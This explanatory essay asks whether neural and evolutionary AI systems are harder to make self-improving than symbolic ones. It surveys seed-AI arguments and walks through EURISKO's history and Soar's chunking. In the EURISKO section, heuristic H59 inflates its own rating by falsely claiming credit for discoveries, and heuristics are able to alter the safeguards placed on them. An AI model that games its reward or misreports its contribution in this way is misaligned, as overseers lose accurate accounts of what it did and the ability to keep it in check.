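# Whether neural networks and evolutionary algorithms are harder to make self-modifying than symbolic architectures

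## The claim and what it would take to test it

In artificial intelligence (AI), self-modification means that a system changes its own rules, weights, program or learning procedure, for better or worse. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this as the basic argument for an "intelligence explosion". The argument requires a narrower kind of self-modification, called recursive self-improvement, which makes a system better at making further improvements to itself.

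Most self-modifying software falls well short of that. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs so they run faster. Running it on its own source code might make it 20% more efficient. A second run might gain perhaps 3%, and after a few more rounds the gains reach zero.

According to an old claim in AI theory, a system built on neural networks or evolutionary algorithms would have more trouble deliberately improving itself than one built from readable symbols, because what it has learned through training, search or experience is opaque or scattered over many parts.

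A symbolic architecture holds its knowledge in explicit rules, programs or logical statements. A lender's program might contain the line "approve if income is at least 3 times debt", which does what it appears to do. *Making a Mind Versus Modelling the Brain* (Dreyfus, 1991) describes the project behind such systems as a search for primitive elements and logical relations, in a person or a computer, that mirror the objects and relations of the world. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon turned that philosophical picture into an empirical claim, the physical symbol system hypothesis, and based a research programme on it. Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, came from the same outlook.

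A neural network contains no such lines. Its behaviour comes from numerical weights, often a great many. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually through a simple non-linear function. People write the training program but not the weights, which the program adjusts until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the right ones. Networks also tend to rely on distributed representation, in which each item of knowledge is spread across many units and each unit helps represent many items, so a search for the one weight that stores the lender's rule will usually fail.

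An evolutionary algorithm varies a population of candidates, scores them, keeps the best and varies those again. The scores measure how well the surviving candidates perform but don't explain why. Candidates can be lists of settings, circuit layouts or whole programs. Yampolskiy notes that when they are programs, engineers may pick a highly modular programming language so that every variant will at least compile.

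### Two wordings

An earlier version of the seed AI entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, stated the claim briefly. A seed AI is an AI designed from the start to understand and rewrite its own code. The entry said that any sufficiently intelligent being could work out how to improve itself recursively, but that some architectures, "such as neural networks or evolutionary algorithms", "may have a much harder time". That sentence has since been removed. The current entry makes a broader criticism, that learning methods so far have not given computers the ability to understand their own programming and improve it.

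A neighbouring entry, LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, makes a different version of the claim. It says the architectures that have trouble are those not designed with self-improvement in mind, and gives neural networks and "large 'hand-coded' projects like Cyc" as examples. It does not include evolutionary algorithms among them. Since Cyc is thoroughly symbolic, the contrast is now between systems that were designed for self-modification and systems that were not, rather than between neural networks and symbolic systems.

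The same evidence bears differently on these claims. If the claim is about material, a symbolic program that fails to improve itself counts against it, and so does a neural network that succeeds. If the claim is about design, it allows that a network built for self-modification might do well and that a set of hand-written rules not designed for it might do badly. The later wording is easier to defend, but it is close to trivial, because systems not designed for a job are usually worse at it. It has content only if we specify what a design for self-modification would include, and the traditional answer is readability.

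### Why readability should help

The term *seed AI* comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) defined a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Much of his case concerns a mind's access to its own workings. He observed that people can think about their thoughts but not about individual neurons. They cannot watch themselves form a memory or strengthen a skill, let alone adjust the process by hand. A program with access to its own code would not have this barrier. Yudkowsky also proposed giving it a sense for code, comparable to vision, because human programmers lack one and, in his view, write fragile programs as a result.

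Yudkowsky also thought that deliberate design could make changes that blind search could not. Evolution keeps a change only if it helps immediately, so it cannot assemble several changes that help only in combination, as engineers routinely do. He allowed that directed evolution might help with modular subtasks that have clear measures of performance, but he regarded it as design-and-test without intelligence at each step, and he wondered why anyone building an intelligence would settle for that.

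His most useful contribution here is a distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, an improver of roughly constant intelligence works on a growing body of content whose parts build on one another. His example is human culture, in which knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire while the brains that acquire it stay much the same. In strong self-improvement, improvements to the content also make the improver more intelligent. By this standard, an ordinary neural network in training is a weak case, since its weights change but the training program does not. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm is also a weak case, and Yampolskiy likewise expects such methods to tune a program's settings while leaving its overall algorithm much as it was. But so is a symbolic program that adds rules by a fixed method. The distinction depends on which part of the system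 changes, and hardly at all on whether the system is neural, evolutionary or symbolic.

*Levels of Organization* does not argue for symbolic architectures either. Yudkowsky listed neural networks and genetic algorithms alongside search trees and semantic nets (a standard symbolic way of diagramming knowledge) as tools that do not amount to a mind on their own, and he called semantic nets "poisonous to AI research". He did praise EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own heuristics, and regretted that hardly anyone had reused its design. He singled out the heuristics' ability to be broken into parts and to modify themselves.

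He was also quite pessimistic about what a dim system could do with readable code, which is useful only to a system competent enough to understand it. An optimizing compiler transforms code without changing the algorithm. A somewhat better system would grasp what a stack (a last-in, first-out store) implemented as a linked list has in common with one implemented as an array, but in 2002 he thought even that was beyond any AI working on its own. A young seed AI would have to work only on small parts of itself, using simple measures of success supplied by its programmers.

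In *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, Muehlhauser and Salamon call an AI transparent if its programmers wrote its code explicitly and largely understand it, and opaque if its creators do not understand it in this way. Their example of an opaque AI is a messy ensemble of modules, which different teams might have written for different purposes in different languages. All of that code could be symbolic, with no neural network involved. Their examples of transparent AI include the Gödel machine, which changes itself only after a proof, and many of the reinforcement learners of the day, which are programs that learn from reward. A programmer may well understand a reinforcement learner's code but have little idea what it has learned.

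One commenter on the draft objected that transparency is a sliding scale from complete understanding to none, with much that is only partly understood in between. That seems right. A part is transparent to the degree that someone, including the system itself, can read it and predict what a change to it will do, so a part may be transparent to an engineer but opaque to the system that contains it, or the reverse.

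### The connectionist version

A similar worry arose earlier in the debate between symbolic AI and connectionism, the study of neural networks as models of the mind. In *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy*, Marvin Minsky (1991) judged purely numerical networks bad at reasoning and purely logical systems bad at representing the uncertain, approximate and analogical connections that new hypotheses come from. He wanted systems that combined the two. In later work he noted that many learning machines had learned useful things but none had gone on to reflect on its own thinking, and he suspected this was mainly because they represented knowledge as numbers.

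The philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith offered a different diagnosis in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993). They thought that knowledge can be in a network without being available to it. A network may respond correctly to a regularity but be unable to examine it or put it to another use. On their account, a human mind does better because it "enriches itself from within by re-representing the knowledge that it has already represented", a line Dennett (1993) quotes in his commentary, *Learning & Labeling*. Brook's *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription* sets out the underlying hypothesis that implicit knowledge becomes steadily more explicit and accessible as the mind repeatedly redescribes it.

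Connectionist models of the time captured only the early part of this account. James McClelland had built a network that modelled how children judge a balance scale. In a chapter of *Taking Development Seriously: A Festschrift for Annette Karmiloff-Smith*, edited by Thomas, Mareschal and Knowland, he recalls that his work had addressed the implicit knowledge but not the redescription, which Karmiloff-Smith considered more important. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that simple networks could model the first level of representation well, but that the later levels would need an extended kind of model that nobody had yet specified.

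This research was developmental psychology about how children become flexible, not about machines that rewrite themselves. Still, the missing ability is the one a self-modifying system would need first. The diagnosis is also more hopeful than Minsky's, because a process of redescription might be added to a neural network, while the numbers Minsky blamed can't be removed from one.

### Four steps and three parts

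Deliberate improvement takes four steps. The system, or someone acting for it, has to read a part well enough to know what it does, predict the effect of a change, write the change, and test the result.

Sotala (2012) states in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that to modify itself, a mind must understand its own architecture well enough to know which modifications are sensible. He suggests that designers could deliberately make an AI easy to understand and modify, and the AI might even read its own design documents. An upload, a human mind copied into software, may find this harder, especially if neuroscientists still do not fully understand the brain when uploading becomes possible.

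Writing the change is the easy step in self-modification. A computer overwrites a weight as easily as a letter in a program's text, so the old claim that neural networks and evolutionary algorithms are harder to make self-modifying than symbolic architectures can hardly be about that step.

Testing can partly replace reading a system and predicting the effects of a change. Sotala imagines a digital mind making thousands or even millions of copies of itself, trying a different modification on each and deleting those that don't improve. An upload could do this as well as a cleanly structured program could. An evolutionary algorithm is the extreme case, since it relies entirely on testing. How practical this approach is depends on how many attempts the search needs, what resources each test takes and how much harm the tests miss. Sotala concedes that some modifications could cause unforeseen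 long-term problems, so he proposes long and intensive trials. He also mentions formally proving what a change will do, which relies on prediction again.

Opacity therefore makes two of the steps require a lot of effort, and it is unclear how much of that effort a system can avoid by testing more. Whether self-modification is "much harder" overall depends on the total effort required, which can't be determined from a definition of "neural network".

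A test must also distinguish between the parts of itself that a system might change. These include its learned content and its learning procedure, meaning the algorithm, code and data that produce that content. Systems based on language models, which are networks trained to produce text, also have a scaffold, which is the ordinary program around the model, with its prompts, tools, memory and control flow.

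A neural network's learned content consists of weights, which are hard to read, but its learning procedure and scaffold are programs written by people. Similarly, people may not understand an evolved design, but the code that mutates and selects designs fits on a page or two. Calling the whole system opaque ignores this difference. The old claim could be right about weights but wrong about the code that trains them.

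### A loan rule, written twice

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose algorithm rejects black mortgage applicants although it never receives their race as an input. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution, they write, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it does this. A learner based on decision trees or Bayesian networks (diagrams of probabilistic dependence) is much easier to inspect, and an auditor might discover that it uses the applicants' addresses. All of these systems learn from data, so the difference in transparency cannot come from learning itself.

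A much smaller lending model shows where at least some of the difficulty comes from. A single artificial unit can apply the rule "approve if income is at least 3 times debt" by giving income a weight of 1 and debt a weight of −3, then approving whenever the weighted total is zero or more. Raising the bar to 4 times debt only requires changing −3 to −4. The unit is as easy to edit as the written rule, so this example doesn't support Minsky's suspicion of numbers.

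Now pass the inputs through two hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output:

h1 = 2·income + debt
h2 = income + debt

For the same rule, the output unit needs weights of 4 on h1 and −7 on h2:

4·(2·income + debt) − 7·(income + debt) = income − 3·debt

An applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 10 produces h1 = 80 and h2 = 45, so the score is 320 − 315 = 5 and the applicant gets the loan. Raising the required ratio of income to debt from 3 to 4 changes the output weights from 4 and −7 to 5 and −9. The same applicant now scores 400 − 405 = −5 and is refused.

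The change from 3 to 4 is still in there, but no single number in the network goes from 3 to 4. Other edits to the output weights behave in ways that few people would guess by looking:

| Weight on h1 | Weight on h2 | Who gets a loan |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −7 | anyone with income at least 3 times debt |
| 5 | −9 | anyone with income at least 4 times debt |
| 5 | −7 | anyone with income at least two-thirds of debt |
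| 4 | −9 | nobody with an income |
| 4 | −7.2 | anyone with income at least 4 times debt |
| 4 | −8 | only people with no debt |

Making only half of the correct edit is disastrous in one direction or the other. Changing −7 to −7.2 alone has the same effect as the full edit, because only the sign of the score matters and 4 and −7.2 are in the same ratio as 5 and −9. Changing it to −8 instead makes the bank refuse to lend to anyone with any debt.

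Shared units make it worse. Suppose a second output subtracts h2 from h1, which recovers income, and the bank uses the result to set credit limits. An engineer could get the stricter loan rule by leaving the output weights alone and lowering the debt weight inside h1 from 1 to 0.75. The loan decisions would be exactly right, but the credit limits would now be based on income minus a quarter of debt, and a test that covers only loan decisions would not detect this.

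So the edit is hard to read because the rule is distributed, not because it is numerical. A programmer could write "let A be twice income plus debt; let B be income plus debt; approve if 4A is at least 7B", which is an explicit symbolic rule but exactly as obscure as the network.

The example makes neural networks look easier to analyze than they are, because it is linear. Anyone can multiply its layers together and recover the weights 1 and −3 in two lines of algebra. Real networks put non-linear functions between their layers, so the layers do not collapse into one, and the effective rule can vary from one input to the next. They also have far more than two hidden units. The example shows that distributing the rule across weights is enough to hide an edit, but not how well this would hide an edit in a full-sized network.

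### Improving the process instead of the product

Another way to get the stricter lender, without reading the weights, is to relabel some past applicants according to the new rule and train the network again.

In his argument about self-improvement, Chalmers calls a method of producing AI extendible if people can easily improve it and so get more intelligent systems. He argues that direct programming is likely to be extendible, since almost every program yet written could be better. He argues that machine learning and artificial evolution are likely to be extendible too, because people can improve the learning or evolutionary algorithm and run the process for longer without having to understand the system it produces. Chalmers doubts that direct programming will be the method that succeeds.

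His example of a method that is not obviously extendible is brain emulation, the simulation of a brain in close detail. Past a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately gives the same brain. In the terms used above, emulation copies learned content without supplying a learning procedure that anyone could improve. The lack of such a procedure is a much bigger obstacle to improvement than opacity is.

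This only partly answers the old claim. Human engineers make the first round of improvements. For the process to become recursive, the systems they produce must themselves be good at improving learning procedures. Chalmers relies here on what he calls a proportionality thesis, according to which increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He admits that the thesis could fail, for example if a 10% gain in intelligence yielded 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. An improved procedure also produces a new system and leaves the old one unchanged. Yampolskiy still counts this as recursive self-improvement, arguing that a thorough enough rewrite leaves little of the original self anyway.

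Deep learning, the training of large networks with many layers, has since sharpened the old claim. Training selects the internal structure of these networks, which nobody designs, and nothing in that selection favours the clean division into modules that makes good software easy to revise. A seed AI was supposed to look over its own source code, spot the flaws and fix them. A large network seems a poor candidate for that, even with much better tools for interpretability (research that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs). Networks can still help to build their successors, but each round of this feedback loop requires a training run, which can take months and cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so the loop should be slow. On this view, seed-AI self-improvement does not carry over to deep learning, and anyone who expected it to cause a sudden leap in AI capability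 should consider such a leap less likely.

The most direct reply is that the source code of a deep learning system is the code that defines the network, gathers the data, runs the training and deploys the finished model. The weights are more like compiled code, the machine-level output that programmers rarely read or edit by hand. An AI that can program can work on all of the source code. This is Chalmers's point with the AI doing the engineer's work, and it does not change the cost of the training run.

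Others dispute the claim about weights. Predicting how a protein folds without simulating the physics once looked hopeless, but networks learned to do it, and perhaps they could also learn to predict the effects of edits to weights. Sceptics answer that the right adjustment depends on how the network performs on actual data, so finding it may require roughly the same work as training. Researchers have already steered trained networks by direct intervention, which shows that some deliberate changes are possible but not that they take less computation than further training.

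A third group of replies is about ways an AI could improve without rewriting its mind. It might compress its own network to run faster, or write special-purpose tools, much as people who are very bad at large logic puzzles have written programs that solve them. Gains in speed may run out quickly. It is harder to put a limit on what tools could add, though they don't change the network's weights.

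A sceptic might still object that intelligence may always grow more slowly than the computing power used to produce it, however good the algorithms are. But networks have needed far more data than a person does to learn comparable things, which suggests that they could improve a good deal before reaching any such limit. The limit would also constrain a perfectly readable seed AI just as much, so the objection has little to do with opacity.

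A fair test of the old claim has to record separately, for each system, which part changed, how the system or its makers chose the change, how they checked it, and whether the system became any better at changing itself. It should also record who did the work. Yampolskiy reserves the term "direct recursive self-improvement" for cases in which the system makes all the modifications itself, and calls the process "indirect" when people or other systems share the work. An engineer who reads a network's weights and repairs them has shown that an engineer can read the weights, but not that the network could have done the same for itself, which is what the old claim was about.

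## EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own heuristics

EURISKO, the program whose heuristics Yudkowsky admired, grew out of an earlier program, AM. Douglas Lenat presented AM in his Stanford thesis, *AM* (1976), as a model of one part of mathematical research, using heuristics (rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing) to develop new concepts. AM started with about 250 heuristics and about a hundred sketchy concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets. According to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, within an hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers, and theorems such as the unique factorization of numbers into primes.

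Each concept came with a short program, in the language Lisp, that tested whether something was an example of it. AM made new concepts by editing these programs and then looking for things that passed the edited test. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, gives the test for whether two sets are equal:

1. If both sets are empty, answer yes.
2. Pick an element of the first set. If there isn't one, answer no.
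3. Check that the second set also contains it. If not, answer no.
4. Remove it from both sets and start again.

Two randomly chosen sets hardly ever pass the equality test, and one of AM's heuristics was to loosen any test with so few successes. AM dropped step 3 and, in one version, changed step 4 to remove any element from each set. The new test succeeds when both sets run out of elements together, so it checks whether they have the same number of elements rather than whether they are equal.

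AM's later definitions ran to half a page, and edits to definitions that long seldom produced anything useful. AM also could not add heuristics, so it explored number theory with rules written for sets. Lenat at first thought the second problem was the important one, and he expected to fix it easily by making heuristics one more subject for the program to explore.

### Heuristics that edit heuristics

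Lenat took about six years to produce EURISKO. As he describes in *EURISKO* (1983), the program kept its knowledge in units, which are records with named slots. The unit for a weapon in a war game had slots for the damage the weapon did and how worthwhile it was to have on a ship. A heuristic was also a unit. One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant to the current task, another held a slower test of whether it really was, and others held the actions to take. Units also had a rating called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, which rose or fell with their past performance. A heuristic could therefore create, alter or rate another heuristic with the same operations that it applied to sets or weapons.

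Lenat traces one such edit. A heuristic labelled H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic called for generalizing anything with a record like that, so EURISKO added the task of generalizing H12 to its agenda, a ranked list of tasks. When that task came up, a third heuristic changed the AND joining the conditions in H12's quick relevance test to OR.

The edited copy, H12′, passed its quick test much more often than H12 did, but it turned out to be relevant no more often. The quick test was meant to rule out hopeless cases with little computation, and the looser version only sent more of them on to the slower test. EURISKO deleted H12′ and then wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. They included separate rules against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, loosening the quick relevance test, and changing the main connective in a slot.

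These are sweeping lessons to draw from a single bad edit, but EURISKO gave each new rule only some chance of being followed and recorded how it performed. The first rule became permanent, as did a variant of the second. EURISKO had become slightly better at editing itself, but only in that it would waste less time on one kind of bad edit.

A heuristic called R26 made a more constructive change to itself. R26 compared two slots of a concept and, if one was unexpectedly more interesting, defined a new concept with that slot's contents in the other slot. When EURISKO applied R26 to R26, it produced a version whose quick relevance test also required plenty of spare computing time. This condition mattered more for R26 than for most heuristics because R26 was slow and tended to generate a lot of work. Lenat reports that the new version's Worth rose, the original's fell, and EURISKO eventually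 archived the original.

EURISKO was less successful at modifying other parts of itself. Lenat had also represented its control loop, which chose topics, tasks and heuristics, in units so that the program could rewrite it. He reports that these changes always caused bugs, which he attributed to the program's inadequate knowledge of programming and of models of learning. Although the loop was in the same readable format as the heuristics, EURISKO could not predict the effects of changing it.

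EURISKO had slightly more success with individual Lisp functions. In Lisp, EQ tests whether two things are the same object in memory, and EQUAL, which is usually slower, tests whether they have the same contents. EURISKO correctly conjectured that whatever passes EQ also passes EQUAL, and began to swap the two in its own code. Changing EQ to EQUAL was mostly useless. Most changes from EQUAL to EQ introduced bugs, but a few improved the program.

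### Fleets, circuits and other results

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 units describing the game and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the design, simulated a battle between two fleets, and turned the differences between winner and loser into candidate design rules. It tested these rules against the records of old battles and, if several survived, fought new battles to test them further. Its alterations were random at first, but the rules it kept later limited which alterations it tried.

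The fleet EURISKO entered in the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small missile weapons. Rivals typically brought about 20 ships, each with an enormous gun. In the most common battle, EURISKO had 81 ships left after the first exchange of fire and its opponent had 15. The counts were 70 and 11 after the second exchange, and 46 and 1 after two more. EURISKO's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot.

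The fleet also had one tiny, agile ship that no ordinary enemy could hit. EURISKO got the idea from a simulated battle in which one side's only survivor was a lifeboat that nothing could destroy. In the final, Lenat's opponent surrendered after Lenat pointed out that, if he were losing, he could leave this ship in front, repair all the others behind it and restart the battle as often as he liked.

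EURISKO was good at finding loopholes. Under the rules, the first hit on a crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The hit left 100, which was enough. Lenat admitted that little of this would apply to a real navy.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the old designs illegal or useless. EURISKO won again with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. Most of the general heuristics it had learned about the game were still valid, including one that said the right choice is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. That rule quickly led to a ship with practically no defence, which filled a key role in the new fleet. Something EURISKO had learned about designing fleets had therefore helped it design a different one. Lenat did not report how long the 1982 search would have taken without the old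 heuristics, so it is hard to say how much they helped.

In circuit design, EURISKO looked for devices for three-dimensional chips and used about ten times as much computing time as it had on fleets. Roughly one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. It soon reinvented well-known components such as the MOSFET transistor, which were short expressions in the language Lenat had supplied for describing devices. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor and the project's expert, decided that this language was too low-level, so the team switched to describing devices in terms of conduction paths. Heuristics about symmetry then led almost immediately to a small device that computes NAND and OR at once, which became the basic building block of the team's chip designs.

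Another circuit came from a bad edit to a test. EURISKO often generalized tests by deleting some of the conditions joined by AND, and here it deleted the ones that kept a search for neighbouring regions within the edges of a grid. The grid then wrapped around, and EURISKO produced a remarkably small memory cell that, Lenat notes, would work on the surface of a Möbius strip.

AND has two uses in Lisp. It can join conditions that are independent of each other, or it can mean that the second is safe to check only if the first is true. While working on Lisp programs, EURISKO arrived at the heuristic that deleting conditions was likely to work only when the conditions were independent. A human reader of the code could also confuse the two uses, since both are written the same way.

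Mathematics was less rewarding. Lenat started EURISKO with about 200 mathematical concepts and ran it for some 500 hours, and it considered another thousand. About 200 of these were interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had probably already found most of what such shallow methods could find.

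In a simulation of biological evolution, EURISKO recorded which changes tended to occur together in successful animals, and from then on made those changes together. For example, an animal that became worse at fighting might also become more alert to predators. Lenat says evolution made almost no progress when mutations were random, but went quite quickly when heuristics guided them. This is the paper's clearest claim that learned rules improved how the program made changes, though he gives no measurements.

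### Lenat's share of the work

EURISKO ran for 1,300 hours on a personal Lisp machine, usually overnight, to design the fleets. Each morning Lenat went through the results, removing heuristics he thought were invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. He also caught flaws in design rules that would have wasted much time before EURISKO corrected them. He divided the credit for the victory 60/40 in his own favour and thought that neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone.

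The 60% is only an impression, but Lenat did more than set up the program and let it run. He helped decide which changes survived. In Yampolskiy's terms this was indirect self-improvement, and it is unclear how much of it would have continued without him. Readable heuristics helped Lenat with the pruning, because he had to judge a night's worth of new rules each morning.

One of the first heuristics EURISKO synthesized, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what was so good about it. After monitoring it carefully, he found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, even though it had found nothing.

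Faults of this type were particularly difficult to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard that Lenat put there. He eventually protected a small part of the code from modification by the rest of the system. Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, but EURISKO happened to delete that one among the first.

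H59 complicates the case for transparency. Lenat could find the fault because he could inspect the rule and watch it work, which would have been much harder with a neural network's weights. But EURISKO's access to its own code also made it easier to corrupt, and the remedy was to remove some of that access.

### Why small edits stopped working

EURISKO's first six years are the most useful evidence about the old claim, because the early attempts failed even though every heuristic was written in readable Lisp. When Lenat applied AM-style heuristics to one another, the results were nearly always useless and often worse than useless.

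Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, attributed AM's success to a close fit between Lisp and mathematics. Lisp has mathematical roots, so a few lines of it can define many elementary concepts. Replacing a function, removing a step or combining two definitions often produces another sensible piece of mathematics. AM was exploring short Lisp programs, a large share of which happened to correspond to mathematical ideas, although it had seemed to be exploring the ideas themselves under the guidance of good heuristics.

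Lisp has no such relationship with heuristics. An early heuristic had just two main slots, IF and THEN, and either might hold more than a page of code. Changing that code usually introduced an error. Lenat compared large programs to structures with thousands of pieces in unstable equilibrium, which any random disturbance is likely to break.

Lenat gradually solved the problem by dividing heuristics into smaller pieces. Many heuristics, for example, ended by printing something, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the printing commands there and left out the details they all shared. He repeated this for one kind of test or action after another until no general IF or THEN slot remained. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations began to produce good heuristics again.

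An example with invented numbers shows why length matters so much. Suppose a 3-line piece of code has 10 places where an edit is possible and 5 alternatives at each. That allows 50 single edits and 1,125 pairs of edits. A 60-line piece with the same density has 200 places, which allows 1,000 single edits and 497,500 pairs. If a sensible change requires two matching edits, as in the loan network with hidden units, a blind search has far more combinations to try in the longer piece.

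Each slot also had a standard format and purpose, which gave EURISKO a rough indication of what the code in it was supposed to do and how long it should take. For example, an operation could replace one printing command with another without changing the conditions for running the rule. The new design made the consequences of an edit easier to predict, which readability alone had not done.

Lenat did much of this redesign himself, although EURISKO eventually did some of it too. It defined about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. When circuits started to have hundreds of parts, it split the Parts slot into separate ones for gates, wires and so on. Such changes were rare, but Lenat thought they were among the most important things the program could do in the long run, because without them new material would outgrow its slots, as AM's concepts had outgrown its Lisp.

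He conceded that his explanation was partly circular, since he had drawn his conditions for successful discovery from the same successes and failures they were meant to explain. Still, the before-and-after comparison counts against the view that symbols alone make self-modification easy, because the heuristics were symbolic both before and after the redesign, but small edits tended to be meaningful only after it. The comparison also suggests looking for a better alternative to blind edits, as later agents do when they have a language model propose changes to their code.

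### New concepts have to be usable

Ken Haase, then at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, thought this diagnosis was correct but incomplete. His program Cyrano reworked EURISKO, and its prototype duplicated about half of AM's reported performance. In *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986), he pointed out that AM's first definition of multiplication was only one edit away from its starting point, and that its operation for finding divisors was only five edits away. An exhaustive search would eventually have reached both. He was more impressed that AM defined numbers and then used them to make further discoveries.

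For that to continue, a program must be able to feed its new concepts back into the process that formed them. Haase's example of a failure is an AM heuristic called CANONIZE. It took a strict test and a looser one, such as "these lists are equal" and "these lists are the same size", and looked for a way to rewrite things so that any two that passed the looser test would also pass the strict one. For lists, it replaced every element with the letter T, so (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both became (T, T, T). Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers", and AM's work on number theory began with them.

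Haase (1987), in a second paper, *Discovery Systems*, notes that AM used CANONIZE only that once. The heuristic could recognize only a few kinds of changes to lists, such as reordering or deleting elements, and it could do nothing further with a row of identical Ts. AM also never represented the idea that all lists of the same size form a class, which Lenat supplied when he chose the name.

Cyrano's version produced the classes explicitly, so "all lists with five elements" was itself a concept that the program could group, divide or combine with others. Haase hoped that it would discover modular arithmetic by grouping the numbers again. By 1987 it had not done so, and he still did not know how to choose among the many abstractions it could form. His requirement explains one of AM's dead ends rather well, but he had not yet shown with Cyrano that meeting it would keep a program making discoveries.

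A program might meet Lenat and Brown's requirement that edits be meaningful and still get stuck because its editing methods don't apply to what they have produced. EURISKO's slots kept edits meaningful, and its heuristics about heuristics were supposed to keep its editing methods applicable. Even when these worked, extra rules took time to check, as researchers also found with Soar and PRODIGY, two other symbolic systems that learned rules.

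### The critics and the missing code

G. D. Ritchie and F. K. Hanna doubted that AM had done what its reputation suggested. They used it as a case study of what they saw as a bad habit in AI research, building large, impressive programs without stating clearly what theory the programs embodied. They found AM's techniques obscure despite its performance, and thought this left other researchers with little to build on. Lenat and Brown's paper appeared in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence*. Their account of Lisp answers part of the criticism by offering a reason for AM's performance, but they also concede that the heuristics, which Lenat had originally called the source of AM's power, were only part of the reason.

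Haase called the criticism careful and well thought out, but suspected that it was partly a complaint by theorists about experimentalists. He thought Lenat was unusual among AI researchers for going back to investigate a failure at all. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, disagreed. He called AM a success because it behaved in interesting and novel ways, but a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand why it succeeded and where it failed.

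By the time J. Storrs Hall published *Self-Improving AI* in 2007, attempts to build a program that could learn and improve itself indefinitely had failed for half a century, and sceptics had named the hope the "bootstrap fallacy". EURISKO was one of those failures, but it did make useful changes to its own heuristics for as long as the representation suited them and Lenat was there to remove the bad ones.

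For decades, outsiders could not check any of this against the program, because Lenat kept EURISKO's source code private and later said he no longer had a copy. In November 2023, a Lisp programmer searched for some file names from Lenat's thesis. White_Flame (2023) recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files turned up in SAILDART, an archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory computers, where they had been behind a password until Lenat's death. They included AM, EURISKO and material for Traveller.

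In 2024 a user called seveno4 got EURISKO running in Medley, a modern revival of the Interlisp system it was written for, "with almost no changes". White_Flame's account includes no report of the program repeating its fleet designs, circuits or discovery of heuristics. Reproducing those results would be much harder than starting the program, because it would take many hours of searching and some substitute for Lenat's decisions each morning about what to keep.

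## Soar and PRODIGY, whose learned rules could slow them down

Many of EURISKO's new heuristics were little better than guesses. Soar and PRODIGY, two symbolic systems of the 1980s, added rules to themselves more cautiously. Each worked through a problem first and then stored the useful part of its reasoning as a rule, so the rule was as sound as that reasoning. The learned rules could still slow both systems down, because checking whether a rule applies takes time even when the rule is correct.

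### From an impasse to a rule

Soar keeps its long-term knowledge in if-then rules. A component called the matcher compares the conditions of every rule with Soar's working memory, which holds the current facts. Every rule whose conditions are met fires. Some rules add facts, and others state preferences between possible actions. If the preferences don't settle what to do next, Soar has reached an impasse. It then creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse and can use all its rules to do so.

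Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, described how the program learns from this. The method, chunking, turns the solution of an impasse into a new rule, called a chunk. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, illustrate it with a diagram of lettered facts. The same diagram with an invented story attached might concern a delivery robot that can't choose between the lift and the stairs. Four rules fire in the subgoal:

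1. It is raining and the front door is open, so the hall is wet.
2. The parcel is for floor 3 and the robot is on floor 1, so the robot must change floors.
3. The robot has wheels and the lift is working, so the lift is the only way up.
4. The robot must change floors and the lift is the only way up, so prefer the lift.

Soar traces the result backwards. Rule 4 produced the preference from the conclusions of rules 2 and 3, and those two rules used four facts that were in working memory before the subgoal began. Rule 1 contributed nothing, so Soar leaves out the rain and the door. The chunk is "if the parcel is for floor 3, the robot is on floor 1, the robot has wheels and the lift is working, prefer the lift". Soar also replaces particular objects with variables so the chunk can apply to other parcels. The next time this situation comes up, the chunk fires immediately and there is no impasse.

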